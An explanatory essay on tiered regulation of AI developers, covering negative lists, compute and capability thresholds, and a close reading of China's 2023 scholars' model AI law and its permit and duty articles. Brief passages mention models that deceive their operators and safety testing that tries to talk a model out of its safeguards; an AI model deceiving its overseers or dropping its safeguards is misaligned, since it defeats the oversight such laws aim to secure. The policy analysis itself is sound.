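# Tiered duties for AI developers: negative lists, designation and capability thresholds

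## How a law can place some AI developers in a stricter tier

Tiered regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sorts developers, meaning those who design, train or test an AI model or system, into classes with different duties. Most developers have light duties or none. A minority in a stricter tier must document their systems more fully, run formal quality controls, test for dangerous behaviour and, under some proposals, get a government permit before they start work. The European Union, South Korea and the United States all have laws of this general kind. The plainest version of the idea is in a 2023 draft by Chinese scholars, which no legislature has adopted. It would use a "negative list" to determine who falls into the stricter tier.

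### The negative list

In Chinese administration, a negative list is an official list of items under special restriction. The best known covers market access, meaning which lines of business a company may enter. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issues it jointly with two other authorities. The current edition, *市场准入负面清单（2025年版）* (2025), has 106 items. Six are prohibitions, such as the ban on private capital gathering or broadcasting news. The other 100 are businesses that need a permit, including fireworks factories, fish farms and hotels. For these, local governments must publish the legal basis, technical standards, procedure and processing time.

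A negative list names the restricted activities and leaves the rest open, whereas a positive list names the permitted activities and closes the rest. China Daily's *Negative list updated to further ease market access* (2025) reports that businesses of every type may enter fields outside China's negative list "on an equal and lawful basis", and that regions and ministries may not draw up their own market-access lists. Xinhua's *China further shortens market access negative list to boost business vitality* (2025) puts the national list at 151 items in 2018. It has since shrunk by nearly a third, to 106, though the latest revision also added items for some new technology, such as operating certificates for civilian drones. Xinhua's *China establishes basic framework for unified national market* (2026) records that an NDRC official was still citing the 106-item edition to the national legislature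 in June 2026.

Some unlisted businesses must still make a filing, which means registering information with an authority. Seal engravers, for example, moved from a licence to a filing in 2025. But the market-access list does not include filings, and under the NDRC's explanatory notes, officials may not turn them into disguised permits.

The scholars' draft borrows this device but changes the rule for anything not on the list. Under the market-access list, a fish farmer can usually just begin an unlisted line of business. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the draft, developers of listed AI would need a permit, and developers of unlisted AI would still have to register their products. The AI list would therefore separate heavily regulated developers from lightly regulated ones.

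### Uses, models and companies

Any tiered law involves two separate choices: what to sort into tiers and what test to use.

A law can base its stricter duties on how AI is used, on the model itself or on the company that develops it. Under a use-based law, a language model that writes birthday verses and ranks job applicants would attract the stricter duties only for the ranking. Under a model-based law, the duties apply to a powerful model however people use it. Under a company-based law, they can cover the firm's conduct as a whole, including its security, its vetting of staff and the models it never releases.

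Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for sorting companies rather than uses of AI, at least where the concern is the most advanced AI. They doubt that legislators can foresee the uses of a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks. They also argue that a flaw such as a tendency to deceive would enter a model during training, and that a business using the model later could hardly detect it. Use-based rules also apply to a wide range of businesses. They concluded that, under one such bill in Texas, a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

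One objection to sorting models is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of which would be alarming alone. Banking law often sorts firms for a similar reason, since a lapse in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions do not usually make it more dangerous, and drug law sorts products instead.

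*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, is more skeptical of company-level tests. The working group observed that leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could look small by head count, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build a hugely influential model. A test based on general size would also pull in large firms from other industries that were only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative test, spending of more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI, avoids that last problem because it counts only AI spending. But it would still miss any developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

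### Lists, proxies and findings

The trigger is the legal test that moves a developer into the stricter tier. The most direct kind is an official list, in which an authority names the products, sectors or companies covered. The authority can weigh considerations that nobody knows how to measure, but the result then depends heavily on how it drafts the list. Mingli Shi, a contributor to Webster and Zhou's *Forum* on the Chinese draft, warned that a long or vague list might hold technology back, even though the drafters meant the list to prevent that.

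A law can replace the authority's judgement with a measurable proxy, usually revenue, user counts or training compute (the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Other fields of law often use such thresholds. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important and get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. The threshold is useful because a supervisor can read the figure off a balance sheet, even though a bank with $249 billion can also do harm.

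With AI, the number is a less direct measure of the danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules based on such indirect measures can stop serving their purpose, especially once companies start adjusting their compute to stay under the threshold.

A law can place a developer in the stricter tier based on a direct finding that its model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The finding can come from a test or from expert judgement. Lawmakers can fix the test and the passing score in advance, or they can describe the capability in general terms and leave the assessment to a regulator.

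Capability is a better-fitting trigger than compute, but it can't be measured as early. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it can test capabilities only once there is something to test, and it can count users only after release. A duty to take care over training data does little good if the developer learns only after training that the duty applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that developers will have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one subjects them to stricter duties. However, outsiders can in principle repeat a capability test, while checking a compute figure may require inspecting the developer's computing facilities.

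For these reasons the triggers often work better together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute thresholds and capability thresholds as tools with distinct functions, not as substitutes. The California working group reached the compatible conclusion that if lawmakers use compute at all, they should use it as an inexpensive first filter to identify which developers deserve a closer look.

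### Covering too much or too little

A trigger can cover too much or too little. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the law should cover. A law that used one familiar definition of AI, any system able to achieve goals in the world, would be both. It would cover a program that plays games, but leave out a self-driving car that is dangerous precisely because it fails to achieve its goal, since it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

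Schuett also wants definitions to be precise and easy to apply with ordinary information. These requirements can conflict with matching the law's purpose exactly. A law for "dangerous models" would match its purpose exactly, but no developer could be sure whether it applied. A compute threshold is clearer, but it will include some models that aren't dangerous and miss some that are.

### Counting training compute

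Training compute is so common a trigger that the arithmetic is worth seeing. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. It measures a total here, not a speed. For a language model the standard approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. Running the model forward to predict the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

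Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists the same figure for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. Now take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's threshold for its strictest class of general-purpose models, 10^25 FLOP, falls between the training compute of the two models. The smaller model reaches 63 percent of the threshold and the larger one nearly four times it. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of parameters, since the two training sets are about the same length. But the formula gives equal weight to the number of training tokens, so the smaller model would have crossed the threshold with about 24 trillion tokens.

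The approximation suits a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. A sparse model uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, so N must count only those active parameters. The calculation here also omits compute used after the main training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that later stages, especially reinforcement learning (training by reward), used an estimated 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, and that many observers expected the share to grow. At 20 percent, the smaller model's total would rise to about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold, which it would reach at 37 percent.

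The rules for counting compute can therefore decide whether a model crosses the threshold. They determine, for example, whether the total includes compute spent on generating artificial training data, or work lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Two jurisdictions could set the same threshold but count compute differently, and so regulate different models.

A compute threshold becomes outdated even if compute is counted accurately. As algorithms improve, developers can build capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold starts to miss some of them. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it very unlikely that it reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold then favoured in American proposals. Growth in computing power has the opposite effect, because more models pass the threshold. *Training Compute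 Thresholds* (2024) judged that 10^25 FLOP probably covered several existing models at the time and 10^26 probably none. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. That would be too many if the law meant to isolate the few most advanced models, but the threshold might still be roughly right if it was meant to mark a fixed level of ability.

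### What the stricter tier demands

Technical documentation, a quality management system and safety evaluation recur among the duties of the stricter tier, under varying names.

Technical documentation records how a developer built and tested a system and what limits the developer found. It might list the sources of the training data, the changes between versions, the result of each test and the uses the developer considers the system unfit for. It is valuable because it lets other people check the work. The Chinese draft, in DigiChina's translation, connects such records with accidents and states that developers should be able to trace a fault to its source quickly and accurately.

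A quality management system concerns the company more than the product. It consists of written procedures, named responsibilities and regular checks, so that careful work does not depend on who is on duty. The procedures specify who approves a new dataset, who can stop a release, who investigates a fault reported by a user, and who makes sure the next version does not repeat it. If a developer documented one model well but had not assigned these responsibilities, an inspector would have little reason to trust its next model.

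Safety evaluation means testing a system for dangerous behaviour, failures or misuse. Testers may ask a model for help with a cyberattack, try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards, or give it control of a computer and watch what it does. The results can also help determine whether a model meets a capability trigger, so a developer that enters the tier because of its compute may later face stricter or lighter treatment based on evidence from its own tests.

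The effect of a testing duty depends heavily on who runs the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes a developer's own staff, the contractors it hires and independent third parties. The working group favours adding third parties because there are far more of them, their backgrounds are more varied and they have no commercial tie to the developer. They also need access and permission. The group found that companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research, so outsiders who did it risked a ban from the platform or even legal action. A law that only required developers to evaluate their models would leave those terms in place, and a developer could comply by doing all the testing itself.

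## China's 2023 model law: the list and the permit

A team at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) wrote the 2023 draft. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for internet and information law, led the team. They called the text a "model law" and published version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, shortly after China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would prepare an AI law.

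### The standing of a scholars' draft

A scholars' draft has no legal force, and the government can ignore it. In his introduction to the commentaries in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Graham Webster explains that some such drafts feed directly into the official bill that the National People's Congress, the legislature, publishes for comment. Others stall, and he gives the example of a privacy law that another CASS team drafted in 2005.

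That team started from a stronger position than Zhou Hui's, because a State Council office had commissioned its work in 2003. Zhou Hanhua, who took part, describes the project in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). The team finished its draft in 2005 and published three volumes of research the next year. In 2008 a government reorganisation moved the office's work to a bureau inside a ministry, and the project lost momentum. Zhou Hanhua adds that cloud computing and big data were still too new to have caused the privacy problems that later made a law seem urgent. When China's privacy law took effect in 2021, it contained little of the 2005 text.

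The AI draft came out of a CASS research project, and its explanatory note presents it as a reference for legislators. Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise that led the English translation, describes the drafters as non-governmental experts in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*. It adds that CASS is influential in general, but observers had not usually counted it among the key actors in AI policy.

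The CASS team issued version 1.1 within a month, as Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) records, and later issued versions 2.0 and 3.0. The official process has moved more slowly. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that the State Council listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, promising only to advance legislation for AI's "sound development". According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, AI legislation is on the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that a group at Nanjing University became the third set of scholars to publish a proposal.

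So the model law is a poor guide to what China will enact, but its articles on the list and the permit are detailed enough to show how such a system might work and where problems would probably arise.

### Who writes the list

Article 23 gives the job to the national AI regulator, a new National AI Office that the draft would create. The office would "take the lead" in writing the negative list, which implies that other ministries would have a say, and would update it periodically. It would have to consider two things:

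- how important the AI is to economic and social development;
- how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or destroyed it, or illegally obtained or used it. The harm may be to national security, the public interest, the rights of people and organisations, or economic order.

Software that balances a national power grid would rank high on both criteria, and a photo filter would rank low. Most of the interesting cases, such as a credit-scoring model or a popular chatbot, fall in between, and the article gives no weights, scores or thresholds for them. The harm criterion is also worded rather narrowly, treating AI mainly as an asset that somebody might attack, steal or misuse. A model that deceived its own operators without outside involvement would fit it badly, although the office could presumably still list the model as important.

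The draft does not include the list itself, which was the main criticism in the DigiChina forum. Jason Zhou, a research manager at Concordia AI, wrote that whether the law balanced innovation and safety would depend on exactly what was on the list. He called the draft "hazy" on which capabilities it treats as high-risk. The draft also leaves open how the list would relate to the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi, a privacy lawyer, agreed that success "clearly hinges" on the list and found no details or criteria for it in the draft. Article 23 does contain criteria, but they are far too general for a company to predict whether its product will be listed.

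The drafters answer that a list can change. According to Jason Zhou's summary of their explanatory note, the list balances safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. Discussing version 2.0 in the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*, they again described a list that the regulator updates regularly. Zhou Hui gave a further reason in *人工智能法* (2024), a journal symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. He argued that AI changes so quickly that risk grades with unclear standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. In the forum, the writer Johanna Costigan quotes Wang Jun, another drafter, making the related point that clear obligations can improve the business environment.

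Updating would help fix an outdated list, but it would not help anyone write the first one, and it conflicts with the predictability that Zhou Hui wants. Article 23 sets no interval between revisions and requires neither consultation nor published reasons. Article 73 requires the office to publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect, which gives developers time to apply for permits, but it requires only that later revisions be published promptly. A company halfway through a two-year project could therefore find its product on the list and, on a literal reading, need a permit at once.

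Shi had doubts about the office too. The drafters want a single regulator to avoid what Chinese officials call "nine dragons governing water", meaning several agencies claiming authority over the same matters. China's privacy law already gives one agency, the Cyberspace Administration, a coordinating role, yet supervision remains split among several ministries. In Shi's view, the new office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and the law would have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Otherwise the office might struggle to coordinate them.

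### Listed products and named foreigners

Article 23 lists the products and services that need a permit, so one company can be in both the stricter and the lighter tier. A company that builds a listed train-control system and an unlisted photo filter needs a permit only for the train-control system. For the filter, Article 44 requires the provider to file some basic information and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days after launch.

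The English translation can make the negative list look like a list of companies. In DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which prints the Chinese text after the English, the heading for Article 42 refers to "AI Researchers and Developers on the Negative List". The Chinese phrase more naturally means developers of AI that is on the list. Costigan's description of the list as one of "AI firms and services that are off-limits" is misleading for a similar reason, and it is too strong because a listed product is legal once its developer has a permit.

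Only Article 59, which deals with foreigners, allows firms to be put on the negative list by name. If an organisation or person outside China develops, provides or uses AI in a way that infringes Chinese citizens' rights, or harms national security or the public interest, the office may add them to the list and announce it. It may then restrict or prohibit their AI work inside China. Although Article 59 uses the same list as the permit system, it is a sanction for past conduct, with no application procedure and no way to get off the list. It also covers foreigners who only use AI, whereas the permit rules cover only development and provision.

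### Permission before the work starts

Article 24 requires a permit before anyone develops or provides a listed product or service, and it bans work beyond what the permit allows. The timing is the most demanding part of the system, because a developer needs the permit before it has anything to test or sell.

A list entry such as "medical diagnosis systems" would work, because a company usually knows that it is building one. An entry defined by a dangerous capability would be much harder to apply, because tests could reveal the capability only after the developer had done the work that needed a permit.

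Researchers could also need permits. Article 71 counts designing algorithms, labelling training data, and training and testing models as research and development. Han Xuzhi, a law professor who contributed to the symposium by Yang and colleagues, argues that an AI law should leave pure scientific research alone and regulate only development that aims at a product. Otherwise, he warns, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties. He was writing about AI legislation in general, and Article 24 limits its permit requirement to listed products and services. But a laboratory that built a prototype of a listed product would probably need a permit, even if it never meant to release the prototype.

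Article 25 sets the conditions. An applicant must have:

- the status of a legal person lawfully established in China;
- a Chinese citizen as the main person in charge;
- staff with expertise in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance;
- sound systems for quality management, data security and ethics review;
- technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable;
- emergency procedures suited to the risks;
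- suitable premises, facilities and funding.

Other laws and regulations may add to these requirements. The Chinese text also requires the staff to be dedicated to those jobs and suited to the level of risk, but the English version omits both conditions.

The first two conditions are unrelated to product safety. A foreign company could not hold a permit directly and would need a subsidiary incorporated in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. Article 2 extends the law to work done abroad that affects China's national security, public interests or citizens' rights, and Article 41 requires foreign developers covered in this way to appoint a representative in China. If the work concerned a listed product, however, a representative would not be enough to get a permit. The conditions also exclude individuals, although an individual can be a developer under Article 71.

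Open-source projects would have similar trouble. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, criticised the draft for not treating open-source models differently, since they may come from researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance. A loose group of volunteers would also struggle to get a permit for a listed model in the first place, because it has no legal personality and often no premises or funding to show the regulator.

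Concordia AI interprets the conditions on human supervision and controllable technology as safeguards against losing control of advanced AI. This reading is plausible, especially since the draft's general principles require that humans can always supervise and control AI. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as the translators note, so an official could read "safe and controllable" as a demand for ordinary cybersecurity. The draft does not define a test for whether a system is controllable.

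### The application and the timetable

The application file, under Article 26, consists mostly of proof that the applicant meets these conditions: incorporation papers, evidence of funding, evidence of the responsible person's citizenship, and the qualifications of the specialist staff. The applicant must describe its management systems and how it has put them into practice. It must also submit a security assessment report, a catalogue of its technical documentation and summaries of the logs of its technical safeguards. (The English has "daily summary records", but the Chinese refers to log summaries.)

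Some of these requirements are odd for a company that wants to start developing something new. It cannot have logs of safeguards it has not yet run, and there may be no system to assess. The article does not distinguish between applicants about to start development and those about to release a finished product. The regulator would also receive only a catalogue of the technical documents, and the draft does not require it to test the AI before deciding. A first decision would probably depend more on the company's organisation than on its model.

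Under Article 27, the office carries out a preliminary review within 10 working days and may ask for missing or corrected material. If the file is complete, the office must decide within 45 days of accepting the application. The head of the office can extend this deadline by 10 days, and the office must tell the applicant why.

The English and Chinese texts differ on when these periods begin. In the English, the preliminary review follows *receipt* of the application and the 45 days run from *acceptance*, so the two periods could come one after the other. The Chinese uses the same word, *shouli* (acceptance), for both, which puts the preliminary review inside the 45 days. Take an application that reaches the office on Monday 2 March 2026, and count the 45 and 10 days as calendar days, since the article reserves "working days" for the first period:

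| Step | Office accepts on 2 March | Office accepts after the preliminary review |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review ends | 16 March | 16 March |
| Decision due | 16 April | 30 April |
| Decision due with extension | 26 April | 10 May |

If the file is complete, the longest wait is 55 days on the Chinese wording and 69 on the other reading. An incomplete file could take longer, because the article does not limit how often the office can ask for more material or specify whether the 45 days stop running while the applicant prepares it.

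The office treats an application as withdrawn if the applicant fails, without a good reason, to supply material on time, but Article 27 does not grant a permit by default if the office is late. The office must give any refusal in writing, with reasons. Version 1.0 has no article on challenging a refusal, though the drafters told the European Chinese Law Research Hub that version 2.0 lets companies seek an administrative review or sue.

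### Keeping the permit

Article 28 sets out two steps for taking away a permit. The office may first suspend the permit and set a deadline for corrections if the developer has broken the law and has also had a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. It may then revoke the permit if the developer misses the deadline or has another incident or penalty after the suspension. A developer that obeyed every rule but still had a serious accident would therefore keep its permit under this article. Article 54 partly fills this gap by letting the office order a halt to activities it believes may cause harm.

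Each permit states how long it lasts and what it covers, but the draft sets no standard length. The holder may apply for renewal six months before the permit expires. A holder that stops the work has three months to apply for cancellation.

Article 29 also requires a new application when the holder goes beyond the permit's scope, or when a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk. AI developers might find this the hardest rule to comply with. The Chinese and English texts both refer to a *change* in risk, so on a literal reading the rule covers an update that makes a system safer. The developer has to judge whether the risk has changed. The article also does not specify whether work may continue under the old permit while an application is pending, and given the ban in Article 24, a cautious company would wait. If it released a significant update every three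 months and each application took the full 55 days, it would spend more than half its time waiting. The drafters could have avoided much of this by requiring a new application only for a substantial increase in risk and a simple notice for everything else.

The last three articles on the permit deal with the public. Developers and providers must display the permit number prominently on the product or service (Article 30). Anyone may report unlawful work on listed AI (Article 31), and anyone with doubts about such work may ask the office to explain it (Article 32). The office must respond promptly to both, but has no fixed deadline.

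### Working without a permit

Article 63 penalises anyone who develops or provides AI without a permit or beyond the permit's scope. The office orders them to stop and fines them up to 4 percent of the previous year's revenue.

Article 63 refers to the wrong rule. It punishes violations of Article 32, which only gives people the right to ask for an explanation, but the ban is in Article 24. The error appears in both DigiChina's translation and the Chinese text, which has *di sanshi'er tiao*, "Article 32". The intended meaning is clear enough, since Article 63 repeats word for word Article 24's Chinese phrase for "without permission or beyond the scope of permission". But if the law were enacted with this error, a company facing a large fine could use it to contest the fine in court.

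The second paragraph of Article 64, which the English translation omits, contains a similar error. It cites Article 42 for the duty to cancel a filing, but that duty is in Article 49. Most likely, the drafters renumbered the articles and failed to correct every reference.

The size of the fine is a more serious weakness. The fine is capped at 4 percent of the previous year's revenue, so a company with revenue of 500 million yuan could pay up to 20 million. A start-up that had no revenue that year would pay nothing, though it might well be training a powerful model with investors' money. Article 61, which covers breaches of most of the draft's other duties, avoids this problem. For serious cases it allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan as an alternative to the 4 percent, plus fines of up to 1 million yuan for the managers responsible. But it applies only to Articles 34 to 51, which don't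 include the permit rules. Against a start-up without revenue, the office would have to rely on its order to stop and on Article 65, which puts violations on a company's public credit record.

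## China's 2023 model law: the duties of listed developers

A permit would allow a company to begin work on a listed product. Chapter 4 of the draft covers how the company must then do that work, but most of the chapter applies to every developer and provider, whether or not their products are listed.

### Duties that apply to everyone

Article 33 requires both developers and providers to test AI for security before it goes into use or on sale. Both must also keep it safe and stable throughout its life, publish advice on safe use, repair vulnerabilities and keep records that can be used to trace the cause of an accident. Read literally, the article requires the provider to test a model that the developer has already tested. A second test makes sense for a medical device, but it would be wasteful for a product like a photo filter.

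Article 34 divides responsibility for security incidents more carefully between providers and developers. Suppose a company's chatbot begins showing users fragments of other people's conversations. The company, as provider, must contain the problem at once, tell its users, and report to the regulator what happened, how far the effects spread and how it responded. It must also notify the developer of the underlying model, who must immediately look for the cause. If the fault arose during development, the developer must warn the other companies that offer the model, and suspend or withdraw it until the problem is gone.

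This duty works like a product recall. It is probably the best-designed duty in the chapter, because a fault in one model can turn up in dozens of products. But the article sets no deadlines in hours or days, and a provider that has prevented any real harm need not tell users about the incident unless the regulator disagrees. That exception closely follows Article 57 of China's privacy law, which covers data leaks and is translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021).

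Articles 35 and 36 require providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, describe how the product works and, if a user asks, explain decisions that greatly affect individuals. Developers only have to help. Article 37 requires developers to guard against bias when they label data, design algorithms and run tests, and requires providers to do so by managing the product's inputs and outputs.

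Article 38 requires both developers and providers to manage risk. A developer's risk management system must cover design, data collection, training, the choice of model and testing, while a provider's must cover the product's whole life. In what seems to be another slip, the draft requires providers to keep risk records for at least three years, then repeats the requirement in the paragraph on developers, still naming providers. The drafters presumably meant developers the second time. As the article stands, a developer must share its risk records but need not keep them for any set period.

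Articles 39 and 40 require safety evaluations and ethics reviews "in accordance with relevant national regulations", so Article 39 adds nothing where no other regulation calls for an evaluation. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who contributed to the DigiChina forum, noted that the draft defers in many places to existing rules and technical standards. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, wrote in the symposium by Yang and colleagues that companies were already struggling to tell how evaluations of large models related to ethics reviews, and that the two partly overlapped. Cheng wanted an AI law to set up a single system, but the CASS draft keeps both.

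### What Articles 42 and 50 add

Article 42 requires the developer of a listed product to:

- draw up and keep technical documentation;
- set up and run a quality management system during development;
- carry out safety evaluations during development;
- cooperate with providers on each of these.

Other laws and regulations may add further requirements. In the English version, developers must "maintain" the documentation, but the Chinese verb, *baocun*, means to keep or preserve. The article therefore does not clearly require a developer to update it when the model changes.

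Article 50 gives the providers of listed products a similar set of duties. Their documentation must prove that the product meets the draft's requirements for listed AI, and their quality management system must cover the product's whole life. They must also carry out safety evaluations. (The English calls these "assessments" in Article 50 and "evaluations" in Article 42, but the Chinese uses one term, *anquan pinggu*, for both.)

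Zhou Hui, who led the drafting team, argued in his contribution to Yang and colleagues that the law should give developers and providers different duties because they do different things. He also argued that it should add duties for listed AI so that the burden matches the risk. He wanted the law to turn general principles into measures that companies could carry out and regulators could check. By then the draft had reached version 2.0. In 2025, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept the division between developers and providers.

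Providers must ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a listed product is running autonomously, but developers have no corresponding duty. A railway's staff, for example, cannot take over from a train-control system if its developer left out manual controls. On liability, Cheng Ying makes the related point that service providers have little technical control over the models they offer. A developer's duty to cooperate might extend to building in a way to take over, but requiring this in Article 42 would have been simpler.

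### One product from training to sale

Suppose the negative list includes software that looks for tumours in lung scans. A laboratory trains the model, and a medical-device company builds it into a product and sells it to hospitals. Each has obtained its permit. The main duties would then fall as follows:

| Stage | Laboratory (developer) | Device company (provider) | What one party must give another |
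|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Writes technical documentation, runs a quality management system, evaluates safety, manages risk and bias | No duties specific to this stage | Nothing yet |
| Handover | Cooperates on documentation, quality and evaluation | Prepares its own documentation and risk assessment | Laboratory gives the company its risk records, subject to trade secrets |
| Before sale | Tests security | Tests security, evaluates safety, sets up a whole-life quality system and a way for doctors to take over | Company tells hospitals how the product works, its permit details and how to seek redress |
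| In use | Watches for defects | Keeps automatic logs, keeps risk records for three years, audits at least every two years | Company explains the product's decisions if a hospital asks |
| After a serious fault | Looks for the cause and, if it lies in development, withdraws the product | Contains the fault | Company notifies the regulator, the hospitals and the laboratory; laboratory warns other providers |

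The handover is the weakest point. The only documents the draft expressly requires the laboratory to share with the company are its risk records. The laboratory must also "cooperate" on the technical documentation, but it could do so by sending the whole file, sending a summary or just answering questions. If the company has to prove the product is safe for listed use, it will probably need details of the training scans, such as which hospitals and scanners they came from. The laboratory may regard those details as its most valuable secret.

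In the DigiChina forum, Qiheng Chen praised the draft for requiring upstream developers to help with explanations and risk evaluation. He thought this would stop them from using contract terms or claims of business secrecy to avoid responsibility. He also considered it major progress over China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which treat upstream and downstream companies alike as service providers. He is right about the progress but too optimistic about secrecy, because Article 38 requires the upstream developer to share its risk records only if its trade secrets stay protected. The article omits an obvious compromise, which would be to give the regulator a confidential copy. The upstream and downstream companies would have to settle the matter by contract, and Dorwart expected the draft's division of roles to raise new questions about how such contracts divide liability.

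Article 36 gives the AI's "users", meaning those who make use of it, the right to an explanation. In this case the user is the hospital. A patient whose tumour the software missed could ask the hospital for an explanation but, on a literal reading, could not demand one from the device company.

The example also assumes two separate companies. If one company trained the scanning model and sold it to hospitals, it would be a provider and not a developer, so Article 42 would not apply to it. This follows from the draft's definition of "developers". In DigiChina's translation, the term refers "only to" those who conduct research and development, but in the Chinese, "only" applies to the activity, so a developer is someone who does nothing else. Even the laboratory might not qualify as a developer, because the draft counts anyone who supplies AI commercially as a provider, and its definition of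 AI includes models.

Sorting activities would make more sense, so that a company doing both kinds of work has both sets of duties. Article 7 supports this reading by making people responsible for their respective development, provision and use of AI. The literal reading would do limited damage for a listed product, since Article 50 requires much the same of providers, but it would remove the duty to evaluate safety during development, when problems are often easiest to fix.

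### How much Article 42 changes

Article 42 requires documentation and a quality management system that meet "the requirements of this law", but the law does not specify what either must contain. Articles 26, 33, 42 and 50 mention technical documentation, and Articles 25, 26, 42, 47 and 50 mention quality management. The Chinese text has the same gap. If a developer argued that ten pages on the scanning model were enough and an official demanded a thousand, neither would be clearly wrong.

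The National AI Office could fill the gap, since Article 51 requires it to write rules and guidance and to organise standards. Statutes normally leave technical detail to a regulator, and a format for test reports fixed by law in 2023 would have become outdated. But the draft could at least have listed the subjects to cover, such as training data, test results and known limits. Without such a list, Zhou Hui's aim of measures that regulators can check depends on rules that do not yet exist.

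The added duties also overlap with existing ones to different degrees:

- **Documentation** is mostly new. Article 33 expects every developer to be able to trace faults using the documents "stipulated in this law", but only Articles 42 and 50 actually require anyone to write technical documentation.
- **Quality management** is partly new. Every developer must already manage risk from design to testing under Article 38, and every provider must have internal rules on quality under Article 47. A full system would go further, for instance by controlling who may change the training data.
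- **Safety evaluation** is the clearest addition, because it applies even if no other regulation calls for it and it has to happen during development. But Article 42 does not name the dangers to look for, set a passing standard or require outside testers. A developer that found a serious danger would not have to report it under this article.

A developer with a permit should already have most of this in place, because it had to show this in its application. For these developers, Article 42 mainly turns a requirement for getting a permit into a continuing duty that the office can enforce with fines.

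However, the office would struggle to enforce the law if it could not see the documents. The model law tells it to investigate violations and, where it finds significant risks, lets it summon a company, demand explanations and order an outside audit. The law does not expressly let officials enter a laboratory and copy the technical documentation, which is one of the powers the office would need most. By contrast, Article 63 of the privacy law lets officials inspect premises and copy a company's records.

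### A separate tier for foundation models

Article 43 applies to developers of foundation models, the draft's term for general-purpose models, whether or not the models are on the negative list. A developer could therefore have these duties without needing a permit. If its model were on the list, it would also have to comply with Article 42.

The draft does not define a foundation model, as Jason Zhou observed in the DigiChina forum. Article 43 also sets no minimum for training compute, users or revenue. As worded, it would give a university group that trained a small language model the same duties as the country's largest AI company.

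Listed developers must run systems for managing security risks, the model and its data, in line with national regulations. They must write fair rules for the companies that use the model, help those companies comply with the law, and cut off any that seriously break it. They must not abuse a dominant market position. They must also publish an annual social responsibility report and have an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, supervise the model's development.

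Much of this comes from Article 58 of the privacy law, which requires large internet platforms to set up a mostly external supervisory body, write fair rules, cut off serious violators and publish social responsibility reports. The borrowing makes some sense, because other companies build products on a foundation model much as merchants build shops on a platform. Qiheng Chen described this as a "gate-keeper" role. But the privacy law imposes these duties only on important platforms with many users and complex businesses, and the model law copies them without the size test.

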